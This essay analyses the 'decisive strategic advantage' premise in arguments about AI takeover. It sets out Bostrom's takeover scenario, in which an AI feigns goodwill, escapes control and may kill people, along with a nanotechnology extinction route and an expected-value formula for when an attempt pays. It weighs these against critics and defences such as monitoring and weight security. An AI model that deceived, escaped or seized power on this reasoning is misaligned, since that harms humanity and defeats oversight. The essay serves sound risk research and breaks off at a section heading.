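# Decisive strategic advantage as a premise in arguments about AI takeover

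## What the premise says

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a position strong enough to let its holder take control of the whole world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the later debate about the dangers of advanced AI. Many arguments that AI could end human control over the future rest on the easy-takeover premise, above all those of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the subject. This premise holds that some AI system will one day have a DSA and that it could take over without much trouble, would almost certainly succeed if it tried, and could do so in many different ways.

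If the premise is true, people survive and keep a say in their future only as long as the AI allows it. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains that while no AI is able to take over, an AI can have bad motives without everyone dying. Once an AI is able to take over, the outcome depends on how it makes its choices. Bostrom compares the human position with that of gorillas, whose fate, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* page, now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

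The premise concerns only what the AI could do and leaves open what it would want. Carlsmith compares the situation to running a small scientific experiment beside a supervolcano. The experimenters badly need the volcano not to erupt, though they may have excellent grounds for thinking it won't. Similarly, a civilisation that faces such a powerful AI has to be right about the AI's motives. Carlsmith suspects that much of the scepticism about AI takeover comes from doubt that any system will ever have so much power, and he thinks people who really accepted that an AI would have it would worry a good deal more.

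### The definitions

Under Bostrom's definition, which Carlsmith quotes in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), an agent has a DSA if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A DSA is therefore an ability, and a system could have one for years without using it. The advantages don't have to be technological. Money, allies or a trusted place inside a government would also count, to the extent that they helped.

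A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is a system that thinks far better than humans in almost every field people care about. The term describes a system's abilities, while a DSA describes its position relative to everyone else, and neither implies the other by definition. A superintelligence on a disconnected computer, or one surrounded by its equals, might be unable to dominate anything. A system with large gaps in its abilities might still gain a DSA if it excelled at the things a takeover requires or if people had already put it in control. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence could well end up with a DSA, but he needed a separate argument for that claim.

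Takeover means that one or more AIs gain control of the world and leave humanity permanently without power. People might survive it, and even live in comfort. Human extinction does not count as a takeover if no AI ends up in control.

The definition doesn't require violence either, though some dispute this. In the discussion under Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), one commenter preferred to speak only of violent or unlawful seizures of power, since that is what most people mean by plots to take over the world. Another replied with the example of an AI that invents an ideology so infectious that people submit to it voluntarily. Under the definition used here, this is also a takeover if the humans never regain their power. Carlsmith focuses mainly on AIs that aim at takeover, meaning that they choose a plan partly because they predict it will lead to one.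 He adds that a takeover may begin with a system that has more modest aims, such as somewhat more freedom or somewhat better odds of survival.

### Four claims in one

Carlsmith's statement of the premise is stronger than Bostrom's definition. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* states the premise that some AIs will be so capable that they could take over the world "very easily, with a very high probability of success", and will have a very wide variety of methods to choose from. He describes a similar formulation in the 2025 essay as "a bit stronger" than a DSA, though close to it.

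Bostrom's definition requires only that a system's advantages be sufficient for takeover, so a system might meet it without being able to take over easily and by many methods. It might have exactly one way to win, such as a flaw in a military command network that it could exploit once, or it might be able to win only after a long and ruinous war.

Together with what Carlsmith writes around it, the premise contains four claims that a reader can accept or reject separately:

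- One system is enough, without help from other AIs.
- If the system tries, it is nearly certain to succeed.
- Many routes to takeover are open to it.
- The world it would win is worth having, by its own lights.

Carlsmith finds that the classic arguments typically describe a single superintelligence acting alone, whose position he calls a unilateral DSA. He considers their neglect of takeovers by several AIs together a weak point. What counts as "one system" depends on the rule used. In 2024 he counted all instances of an AI as a single agent if they shared a lineage and worked towards the same outcomes in the world, including copies, updated versions and successors trained to have the same goals. By 2025 he leaned towards a simpler rule, on which each copy of a set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is a separate AI. He expected this rule to have odd results too, and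 he was still inclined to call it a unilateral takeover if one copy escapes and then multiplies. A million copies of a model working together from the start are one agent on the older rule and a million on the newer. The claim that one system is enough is therefore much easier to make true on the older rule, and two sides that count differently may be arguing about different claims.

The claim of near-certain success matters because "could take over" can mean anything from a long shot to a sure thing, just as it can when we say a person "could" rob the local drug store and get away with it. An AI's attempt also has some probability of success, so *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* concludes that there may be no particular moment at which an AI acquires a DSA. There might just be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the one before. Bostrom's definition sets no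 threshold. The premise puts the probability close to 1, which is a much stronger claim than that an AI would have a real chance. Unlike an AI that is practically sure to win, one with a 60% chance has to consider what happens to it in the other 40% of cases.

Being nearly certain of success is distinct from having many routes to it. An AI that a government had put in charge of its entire arsenal might have only one route to takeover and be sure that it would work. Carlsmith expects that the two will usually go together in practice, because a plan that is easy to carry out is probably robust to many obstacles, which suggests that there are other routes.

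Suppose instead that an AI has ten routes to takeover, each with a 5% chance of success. If a failed attempt leads to shutdown, the AI gets one try, and its chance is 5% no matter how many routes it could have chosen. If it can try all ten and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is still far from certain. But a choice of routes does give an AI a way around its scruples, because an AI with a firm aversion to killing people can look for a route on which it kills nobody.

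When Carlsmith tests whether the rest of the argument follows, he adds a condition that his wording of the premise leaves out, which is that the prize must be worth having. He observes that someone might gladly accept the keys to a peaceful and flourishing kingdom but have no use for it if the only way to get it were to bomb it into a nuclear wasteland. An AI might likewise be able to take over but see little point in it, particularly if the war had knocked out the chips and electricity it ran on. Having to divide the world with other AIs that had different values would also make the prize smaller. One can repair the premise by supposing that the AI is strong enough to have many easy paths to a *favourable* takeover. Carlsmith allows that this may be so, but he points out that each such repair requires assuming that the AI has still more power.

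### An advantage over whom

A DSA is an advantage over others, so it depends as much on the world around the AI as on the AI itself. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to AI within months of the publication of Bostrom's book, in a comment on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group. He wrote that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might fare reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of that time, because the world was completely unprepared. He would have been quite surprised if that were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. He thought it depended on whether capabilities would jump rapidly and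 unexpectedly.

Carlsmith describes how the world might be better prepared for the first superintelligence. Somewhat weaker AIs will already exist, and their work will have changed how hard a takeover is. Some will be earlier generations from the same developer, and large amounts of their labour may have gone into cybersecurity and into looking for holes in the systems that monitor the superintelligence. Unless development has become very centralised, rival developers' AIs will be gaining power too. He adds that it is unclear how much of an advantage a superintelligence would have over great numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans.

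His best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence, one barely capable enough to deserve the name, would escape the strongest containment people could have managed in early 2025, and that various routes to takeover would then become quite plausible, which is weaker than near-certain. He comes close to granting the premise for the world of 2025 but leaves it open for the world in which such a system would actually appear, even though the system is the same in both cases.

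So no test of an AI on its own can establish that it has a DSA. Even if its abilities stay the same, its position gets stronger if people put it in charge of important military or economic functions, or if a war or natural disaster weakens everybody else, and it gets weaker as defences improve. Carlsmith therefore treats the premise as something people can work to make false, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI that no single one could win. But many of the defenders may be AIs themselves, and they might join the attack.

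The premise is also ambiguous about time. An AI might be unable to take over today but able to make itself far more capable within a month and take over then. Bostrom's definition seems to cover this AI, since its present advantages are enough for it to take over eventually. Carlsmith asks separately whether a superintelligence could take over "as is", with self-improvement blocked, and he is much less sure of the answer. His question is more useful to a developer who wants to use such a system for other tasks, because the developer can at least try to block self-improvement.

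### Domination and destruction

An AI could do terrible harm without being able to rule afterwards. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, because a ruler might have to be safe from every existing or future attack. For example, an AI might release a pathogen that kills nearly everyone, then stop running some weeks later because nobody is left to look after the power stations. That AI would not have had a DSA in Bostrom's sense, and there would have been no takeover.

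Writers do not always follow this definition. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* roughly defines a DSA as the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares already use the term that way. Killing everyone is enough under this definition. Across his essays, Carlsmith is thus stricter than Bostrom about how easy taking over must be, but requires less government afterwards.

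A demonstration that an AI could help build a weapon of mass destruction would be directly relevant to the risk of catastrophe. It would support the premise only if combined with an account of how the AI would then keep its hardware running and hold off any survivors. Similarly, refuting the premise would not show that AI is incapable of killing a great many people.

Writers on national strategy also use the term DSA for the advantage a state might gain over its rivals by building superintelligence first, with the AI merely as its instrument. Bostrom offers some support for this use. Miles Brundage, in his *superintelligence review*, summarises the relevant chapter as arguing that a single AI *project* might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals on a global scale.

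The usual example of a state in this position is the United States in the years after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Commenters in KatjaGrace's reading group disagreed about this example. One thought that the country could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities and rebuilding its stock of bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

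The United States never made the attempt, but an AI might. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom holds that much of what stops humans from exploiting a DSA would not restrain an AI. One example is humans' reluctance to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

The easy-takeover premise is about AI systems that pursue their own goals, whoever owns them. We have to know what capabilities a system would need for all four claims to be true of it, and whether the claims could be true of systems that fall short of superintelligence.

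## The argument that a superintelligence could take over in many ways

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both think that to take over, an AI would need enough general intelligence more than any particular weapon or skill. With that intelligence, it could acquire whatever else it lacked, and it would have many ways to do so because intelligence helps with nearly everything. Bostrom argues for this by listing abilities and describing a sequence of events, while Yudkowsky relies more on a comparison with games, where we can be sure who will win without knowing how.

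### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom makes his case in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*. An outline of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reduces the chapter to the claim that a superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to take control of any resources on Earth, including people. Bostrom expects AIs to have uneven skills, and he identifies six, which he calls cognitive superpowers, that would matter most to an AI trying to take over. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 instalment of KatjaGrace's reading group, summarises what each would be useful for.

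| Superpower | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome opposition |
| Social manipulation | Talk its way out of human control, win support, steer what people do |
| Hacking | Steal computers, money and infrastructure, or break out of human control |
| Technology research | Create military force, surveillance or space transport |
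| Economic productivity | Earn money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom counts an AI's ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of the world can do combined. To have the hacking superpower, an AI that already hacks better than any human alive would still have to outdo every government, criminal gang and security firm together, along with any AIs they use. It is easy to believe that such an AI could take over, partly because the definition already puts it ahead of everyone who might resist. It is harder to show that any AI will become that capable, since even a superintelligence could be weaker than several billion people with good tools.

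Bostrom answers that an AI may need only one strong ability at the start, which it can use to gain the others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacked. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* thought intelligence amplification was much more important than the other abilities. Another agreed but pointed out that an AI with superhuman powers of manipulation could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI with plenty of money and only human-level social skills could probably do the same. The AI could get the money by hacking or trading, or through technology research if it understood the economy.

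These chains explain why Bostrom expects a superintelligence to have so many ways to take over. But most of them depend on the same step, in which the AI uses its first advantage to become more intelligent and thereby gains the remaining powers. If self-improvement turned out to be slow or impossible, many of the chains would fail together.

### The takeover scenario and the threshold

The scenario that Bostrom builds from these powers has four phases:

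1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed" AI, which becomes more and more helpful in improving itself.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI takes over most of the work of improving itself, which sets off an intelligence explosion. It may develop any superpowers it was missing.
3. **Covert preparation.** The AI forms a robust long-term plan, pretends to be well disposed towards people, and escapes from their control if it needs to.
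4. **Overt implementation.** The AI carries out its plan in the open, perhaps killing the humans at the outset so that nobody can oppose it.

Only the AI knows that there is a contest until the fourth phase, and by then the contest is practically over. Much of the near-certainty in the easy-takeover premise comes from this, because an AI that can wait until it is sure of winning will win when it acts, however poor its chances were a year earlier. The third phase therefore has to last, and go unnoticed, until the AI's chances become that good.

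Bostrom also defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton that had them could take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton is an agent that is internally coordinated and has no opponents, and a wise one is patient and careful about risks to its own survival. Bostrom thinks the threshold is low enough that human intelligence already exceeds it, as would some sets of skills strong in only a few narrow areas. He estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to run 10⁵⁸ human lives as software.

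The definition of the threshold assumes a singleton with no opponents, whereas an AI attempting takeover would have to defeat its opponents. The threshold therefore does not show that takeover requires little capability. Humanity exceeds the threshold but has not settled the galaxy, partly because it is not a singleton. The threshold does support the claim that takeover would be worthwhile for an AI, because an AI that had already won would not need to be especially clever to achieve very much more.

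### Predicting the win without the moves

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) emphasized speed, warning that an AI would run on a different timescale from its opponents, who would have lost by the time they finished thinking that they should do something. *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This compares components, and whole minds might differ in speed by much less. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) describes a superintelligence that thinks at least 10,000 times faster than a human. At 10,000 times human speed, a year of human thought would take about 53 minutes.

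Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the argument is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), of which MIRI has published a later edition. It holds that a sufficiently powerful mind with any reasonable channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". An internet connection would do, or a conversation. He lists several kinds of system that would already be dangerous, including:

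- one that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself;
- one that understands people well enough to work them like machinery, and can talk to somebody;
- one that can improve itself until it can do such things.

These are close to Bostrom's hacking, social manipulation and intelligence amplification, though Yudkowsky doesn't require any of them to exceed the combined powers of the world.

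His evidence on manipulation includes an experiment that The Spectator recounts in a review of the 2025 book. In 2002 somebody played an AI locked in a box and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, over text chat, to let it out. The player had two hours and nothing of value to offer, and the gatekeepers had been warned that the AI was dangerous. At least two of them let it out anyway. The result is hard to dismiss entirely, since the "AI" was only a person, but a couple of successes in a role-play with nothing at stake are weak evidence of how often real guards would give way.

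According to the 2025 book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, that chapter, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how a program inside a computer could threaten anyone, and whether a decisive technological advantage would take a long time to develop. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes an AI that first pays or blackmails individuals, then gains leverage by hacking the systems that run critical infrastructure, and finally controls its own machines. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know that events would go this way. They distinguish "hard calls" about the future, such as which strategy an AI would use, from "easy calls", such as who would win.

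Their example of an easy prediction is that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, will beat any human player. We can be sure of this although we don't know what moves it will make. We can't know them, because anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it does. *The Problem* adds that when an opponent obstructs one of Stockfish's plans, it switches to another at once. On this view, finding a flaw in one takeover plan is no reason to feel safe, just as a chess player isn't safe from Stockfish after seeing through one threat.

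Chess players can use Elo ratings to quantify their confidence in a result. A player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), which is about one in 1.3 million for an amateur rated 1,100 against an engine rated 3,550. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* expresses similar confidence in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its author would bet a life's savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. The essay also concludes from chess that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

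The formula works because the ratings are based on thousands of recorded games in which both sides started with equal pieces. An AI planning a takeover would start with very little, while people would control the armies, the factories and the power stations the AI runs on. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an experiment in which an amateur played Stockfish with some of the engine's pieces removed. A big enough handicap cancels any difference in skill, since no engine can checkmate with only a king. One commenter replied that Stockfish had never trained on such lopsided positions, so a more general intelligence might overcome a bigger handicap than the experiment suggested.

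Another commenter doubted that chess was the right comparison. Chess has no hidden information and no luck, whereas people act in the world under great uncertainty. Under such uncertainty, an advantage in intelligence may show up only on average over a long time, and a struggle for world domination might be a single contest. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist, for example, would still struggle to make a better weather forecast for a particular day next year. But the commenter's example is about prediction, and an AI would often be able to respond to events as they happened, as a good general does without having foreseen the battle.

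The inference from "we cannot foresee its moves" to "it will win" is sound when we have independent grounds for thinking that one side is stronger at this particular game, with the pieces it has. Past results provide those grounds in chess, but for takeover Yudkowsky and Soares have to get them from what intelligence can do in general.

### Nanotechnology as an example

The takeover route Yudkowsky has most often described uses molecular nanotechnology, or machines built atom by atom. In *AGI Ruin*, an AI with internet access orders custom-made proteins from a commercial laboratory and persuades or pays someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to combine them. The proteins form a crude microscopic factory, which builds better machinery. That machinery makes tiny replicators that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once.

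Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence would do at least this well and might do something better that no human has thought of. He chose nanotechnology because fairly detailed calculations about it already existed, above all in Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992).

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses biology to argue that such machines are physically possible. It points out that algae are already solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and can double their numbers in less than a day. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, will assemble almost any protein from the right instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that evolution has left a lot of room for improvement. It can only build on small changes that are useful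 at each step, and it mostly works with proteins, whose folded shapes depend on forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. They conclude that whoever first mastered the kind of technology Drexler described would gain a permanent decisive strategic advantage, even with a lead of only months.

Umbrello and Baum (2018) are more cautious, writing in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that manufacturing with atomic precision does not exist and may not be feasible. In the discussion *For FAI*, a commenter who designed novel arrangements of atoms for a living accepted that such arrangements were possible, but doubted that only a lack of cleverness stopped people from making a universal assembler out of a few bottles of chemicals. He compared the task to building Lego structures by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. The book's website uses the same comparison for ordinary chemistry.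 It likens the work of ribosomes to joining ready-made Lego sets by hand, and expresses the hope that ribosomes could be used to make tools that place single bricks. The disagreement is thus about whether ribosomes could practicably be used to develop an assembler, and how much laboratory work that would take.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument", and they deliberately left general-purpose atomic manufacturing out of the takeover story in their book. Refuting the nanotechnology route therefore does not refute the argument. But the example still supports the argument, because it is their clearest case of a takeover that is quick, nearly invisible and independent of human industry. Without something like it, an AI would have to rely on people and their supply chains for longer, and according to The Spectator's review, even Yudkowsky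 and Soares expect a new superintelligence to need humans at first. An AI in that position might well win in the end, but it is less clear that it would win *very easily*, which the premise also requires.

Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without a computer the size of a planet. Yudkowsky writes that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program, made such predictions on ordinary hardware. This removed an objection to one step of the route, but the later steps are as uncertain as before.

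### Adding up the routes

If there are many possible routes to takeover, someone could doubt each one and still have to conclude that at least one would probably work. For example, if there are ten independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one works is about 89%. With 21 such routes, it would pass 99%.

The 89% can still apply to an AI that gets only one attempt, if it can work out in advance which routes are sound. The 20% then describes *our* uncertainty about each route, and the AI takes one that works. Yudkowsky and Soares have something like this in mind when they write that in engineering a thousand paths may fail and one success is enough. The comparison with engineering holds for plans that an AI can test by thinking or in private. It is much weaker for plans that can only be tested by carrying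 them out, because a failed takeover alerts everybody, whereas after a failed aircraft the next inventor can try again.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose that all ten routes need the same condition *C*, for example that the AI can copy itself out of its developer's computers without anyone noticing. Then

P(some route works) = P(*C*) × P(some route works, given *C*),

which can never be greater than P(*C*). If *C* holds half the time, the total cannot exceed 50%, no matter how many routes there are. If each route has a 20% chance *when C holds*, the total is 0.5 × 0.89, or about 45%. If each has a 20% chance *overall*, it must have a 40% chance when *C* holds, and the total is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or about 49.7%. Another hundred routes would add less than a third of a percentage point.

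Requiring several likely conditions can limit the chance of takeover as much as requiring one doubtful condition. If every route needed the same five conditions, each 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance of takeover could be no higher than 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To allow a 99% chance of takeover, each of the five would have to be about 99.8% likely.

Yudkowsky could reply that there are also many ways to meet each condition. If an AI cannot hack its way out, it may persuade someone to let it out, or people may connect it to the internet because it is useful there. This is a good reply where the alternatives are different from one another. Escape may not be much of an obstacle for an AI that thousands of companies already use. It is harder to find a substitute for going unnoticed during the covert phase, since most of the routes need it and one good monitoring system might threaten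 them all.

Every route to takeover, including those nobody has thought of, requires that the AI's extra intelligence give it enough power to beat everyone else. Someone who thinks this condition is about as likely as not to hold should put the chance of takeover at around 50% at most, however many routes are listed.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Bostrom begins chapter 6 by attributing humans' dominance over other animals to a slightly expanded set of mental abilities. He suggests that a much greater increase in intelligence would bring extreme power. In his review of the book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that a much larger growth in brains before humans had brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more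 like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

The source of the human advantage is also in some doubt. Bostrom holds that better minds made humans powerful by allowing them to pass on culture. One participant in the reading group observed that this might show only that better ways of storing and sharing information bring power, with general intelligence mattering less. An AI might also have these abilities, but they would help it more in using existing knowledge than in discovering something nobody knew.

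In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They stress that people owe much of their power to technology rather than to their brains. If they are right, an AI's power depends heavily on its tools and permissions, which people can choose separately from how intelligent they make it.

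Kraus (2025) makes a similar argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare. Cheap language models could search a more powerful AI's memory, outputs and emails for signs of plotting. Companies could guard the weights better, and biology laboratories could tighten their security. Kraus also doubts how quickly a superintelligence could invent new weapons, particularly if it were only moderately superhuman. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would simulate what it could, learn far more from existing data than people do, leave wide safety margins in its designs, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this might speed up the work a great deal but thinks self-replicating factories might still be hard to invent.

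Kraus adds that a superintelligence might face billions of other capable AIs as well as billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, because humans would not know how to steer any of these AIs, the AIs could make a deal with one another that excludes humanity. Kraus thinks alignment would not have to be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale. The reply also weakens the case for a unilateral DSA, because an AI that had one would not need the others to join in.

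Other critics think that limits on what can be known or controlled soon constrain intelligence. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out the argument that errors build up as a prediction reaches further ahead, so that past a certain point a planner would need exponentially more resources to consider all the possibilities. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* notes that a weather model that could run experiments would forecast better than one that couldn't, but still couldn't control the weather. A commenter at Understanding AI said that Yudkowsky overstates what pure intelligence can do, citing his 2008 claim that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

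These points count against a superintelligence that foresees everything, but a takeover might not require one. The AI's opponents cannot predict far ahead either, so the AI would need only to predict further ahead and react sooner than they do. The limits on prediction are a stronger objection to the claim that a takeover would almost certainly succeed. If the outcome depends partly on events that no mind could predict, even the stronger side will sometimes lose, and a plan with many steps is more likely to fail by chance.

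Power can depend heavily on other people, as the reading group's discussion of an AI that could only trade shares shows. One member feared that such an AI might gain trillions of dollars and, with them, dangerous influence. Another thought that the world would close the stock markets, or make buyers sign on paper in person, before it let one player own so much. Money, legal authority and reputation are useful only while others accept them. An AI that held most of its power in these forms could lose it quickly once people understood what it was doing. Stolen weapons or a factory under its own control would be harder to take away.

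### Steps that nobody has shown

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor objects that Bostrom can make his case only by using "intelligence" in three different senses. When Bostrom argues that an AI would have all six superpowers, he has to mean that it can already do nearly any mental work that people do. When he argues for an intelligence explosion, he has to treat intelligence as one quantity that feeds its own growth. When he argues that a very intelligent AI could have any goal, he means something narrower, roughly skill at forecasting and finding means to an end. Fodor thinks an AI that is intelligent in the first sense is highly likely to have all the superpowers, and highly unlikely to in the other two senses. But he also thinks a quick takeoff is highly unlikely in the first sense, because separate skills need not all grow together.

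A reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, so an intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, and that a few features of the mind might account for most of human reasoning anyway. Neither Fodor nor the reader had evidence that would settle this. Fodor's objection also doesn't affect part of Bostrom's case, since Bostrom defines superintelligence broadly and the easy-takeover premise concerns what such a system could do once it existed. The objection is stronger against the idea that an AI could start with one superpower and soon gain the rest. Bostrom says this *might* happen, but the premise requires that it almost always would.

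Kraus has a similar complaint about the 2025 book, whose central story follows an AI called Sable as it overcomes a series of obstacles. He writes that none of these successes is guaranteed, and that people could have made each obstacle harder to overcome. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that blocking the routes in the story would leave other routes open. Kraus quotes their comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The regiment's officers could not have listed the weapons that would kill them, but that would have been no reason to feel safe.

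This reply prevents any defensive success from counting as evidence against the premise, because it treats each route that people manage to block as only one of many. It also relies on routes that no one can describe, and therefore no one can check. There might be a great many unknown ways to take over the world, but also unknown obstacles to all of them. A list of imagined routes will tend to leave out those obstacles, because people find it easier to picture a plan than everything that could go wrong with it.

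Even so, it would be unreasonable to count only the routes that people can describe today. If Drexler had never written about nanotechnology, an analyst might have found good defences against hacking and persuasion and declared the world safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when physics permits a concrete feat and any method will do, history suggests that there is often a way. Their example is flight, which people achieved after centuries of unworkable designs. But the people and AIs opposing a takeover would keep adapting, unlike gravity, which stayed the same as aircraft designs improved.

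Researchers can still test indirectly whether an AI could use undiscovered routes to takeover, because those routes would share conditions with the known ones. They can find out whether the AI can hide its plans from monitors, leave its developer's computers unnoticed, or keep its hardware running without human help. If it could do none of these things, most undiscovered routes would be closed to it, along with the known ones.

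## What the premise does in the case for AI takeover

An AI that could take over the world would still need a reason to try. The reason usually given is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. An AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to make paperclips could both use money, computers and protection from anyone who might switch them off, so both have some reason to seek power.

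Bostrom and Yudkowsky combine this idea with the easy-takeover premise. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith breaks their reasoning into steps and finds that most of the steps depend on how easy takeover would be.

### Carlsmith's reconstruction

The argument has six steps:

1. People will build AIs that make plans and carry them out, and that care about some outcome in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to help with it.
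2. Some of these AIs will be able to take over very easily, with near-certain success and by many methods. This is the easy-takeover premise.
3. Most motives that fit the first step will lead an AI to prefer the results of a takeover, at least slightly, to its best benign alternative, which is the option it likes best among those that involve no takeover.
4. Because so many routes are open, the AI will find one that doesn't require anything it is averse to doing.
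5. Because success is so likely, the AI can ignore what would happen if it failed.
6. A rational AI will therefore choose to take over.

Carlsmith defends the first step by arguing that someone who asks an AI to run a company or design an experiment wants it to plan, stick to the plan and get a result. The AI also has to care about outcomes far enough in the future for a takeover to help it. An AI with five minutes to fetch some coffee gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month. He considers this a weak point, because the classic arguments often assume that an AI will care about the whole future of the universe, and a useful assistant wouldn't have to. In his 2025 essay, he mentions longer tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, but sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that plan for an unlimited future.

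How far ahead an AI must look depends on how long its takeover would take. If it could take over and use its new power within a day, even a fairly short-sighted AI might have a motive. The easy-takeover premise therefore supports the first step as well, at least if an easy takeover would also be quick.

The 2025 essay compares the AI's choice to that of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it. In Carlsmith's terms, her choice depends on how content she is with her present job (satisfaction), how much she wants money that she could spend only as a fugitive (ambition), how much she minds lying and stealing (inhibition), and how bad it would be if the police caught her (failure aversion). An AI for which takeover is easy resembles an employee who is sure to get away with it and can take the money in a way she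 doesn't regard as stealing, so she needs only to want the money a little more than she wants to carry on as before.

By 2025 he expected AIs to have the necessary planning abilities and long-term concerns by default. He was much less sure that their incentives would favour takeover, even if they were superintelligent.

### When an attempt is worth it

Carlsmith assumes that the AI weighs its options roughly by their expected value. He gives no formula, but we can write one for a simple case. Let *B* be the value to the AI of its best benign alternative, *T* the value of a successful takeover, *c* the cost of whatever the AI would dislike doing on the way to success, and *F* the value of a failed attempt. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt is worth *p*(*T* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. This is more than *B* only if

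*p* > (*B* − *F*)/(*T* − *c* − *F*),

given that *T* − *c* is greater than *B* and that failure is worse than the benign option. If *T* − *c* is not greater than *B*, the AI won't try even when it is certain to succeed.

| *B* | *F* | *T* | *c* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 101 | 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 101 | 2 | It never tries |
| 100 | 0 | 101 | 0.5 | 99.5% |
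| 100 | −900 | 1,000 | 0 | 53% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.1% |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such quantities in an AI, but they show how much can depend on motives. An AI that would gain only 1% from ruling the world needs to be 99% sure of success, while an AI that would gain ten times what it has now would accept a 10% chance. An AI with an aversion worth 2 and a possible gain of only 1 never tries, unless it finds another route to which its aversion is less than 1. The last two rows differ only in how bad failure is, and the chance of success the AI needs falls from 53% to about 1%.

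The rule is easier to apply when we express it as odds. The AI should attempt takeover if

*p*/(1 − *p*) > (*B* − *F*)/(*T* − *c* − *B*),

which means that the odds of success must be greater than the ratio of what it could lose to what it could gain. Near-certain success makes the left side enormous, so an AI hardly has to think about how bad failure would be. A wide choice of routes brings *c* close to zero. After that, almost any positive gain is enough, which is why the classic argument can get by with an AI that is only slightly ambitious.

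But how "slightly" the AI can want to win depends on how "near-certain" its success is. At a 99% chance of success, the odds are 99 to 1, so an AI that stands to lose 100 by failing will try only if it could gain more than about 1.01 by succeeding. For any chance below 100%, some ambitions are too weak to justify the risk. The argument's fifth step therefore needs a small qualification, because whether the AI can ignore failure depends on how much it wants to win as well as on how likely it is to win.

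### The AI with one paperclip

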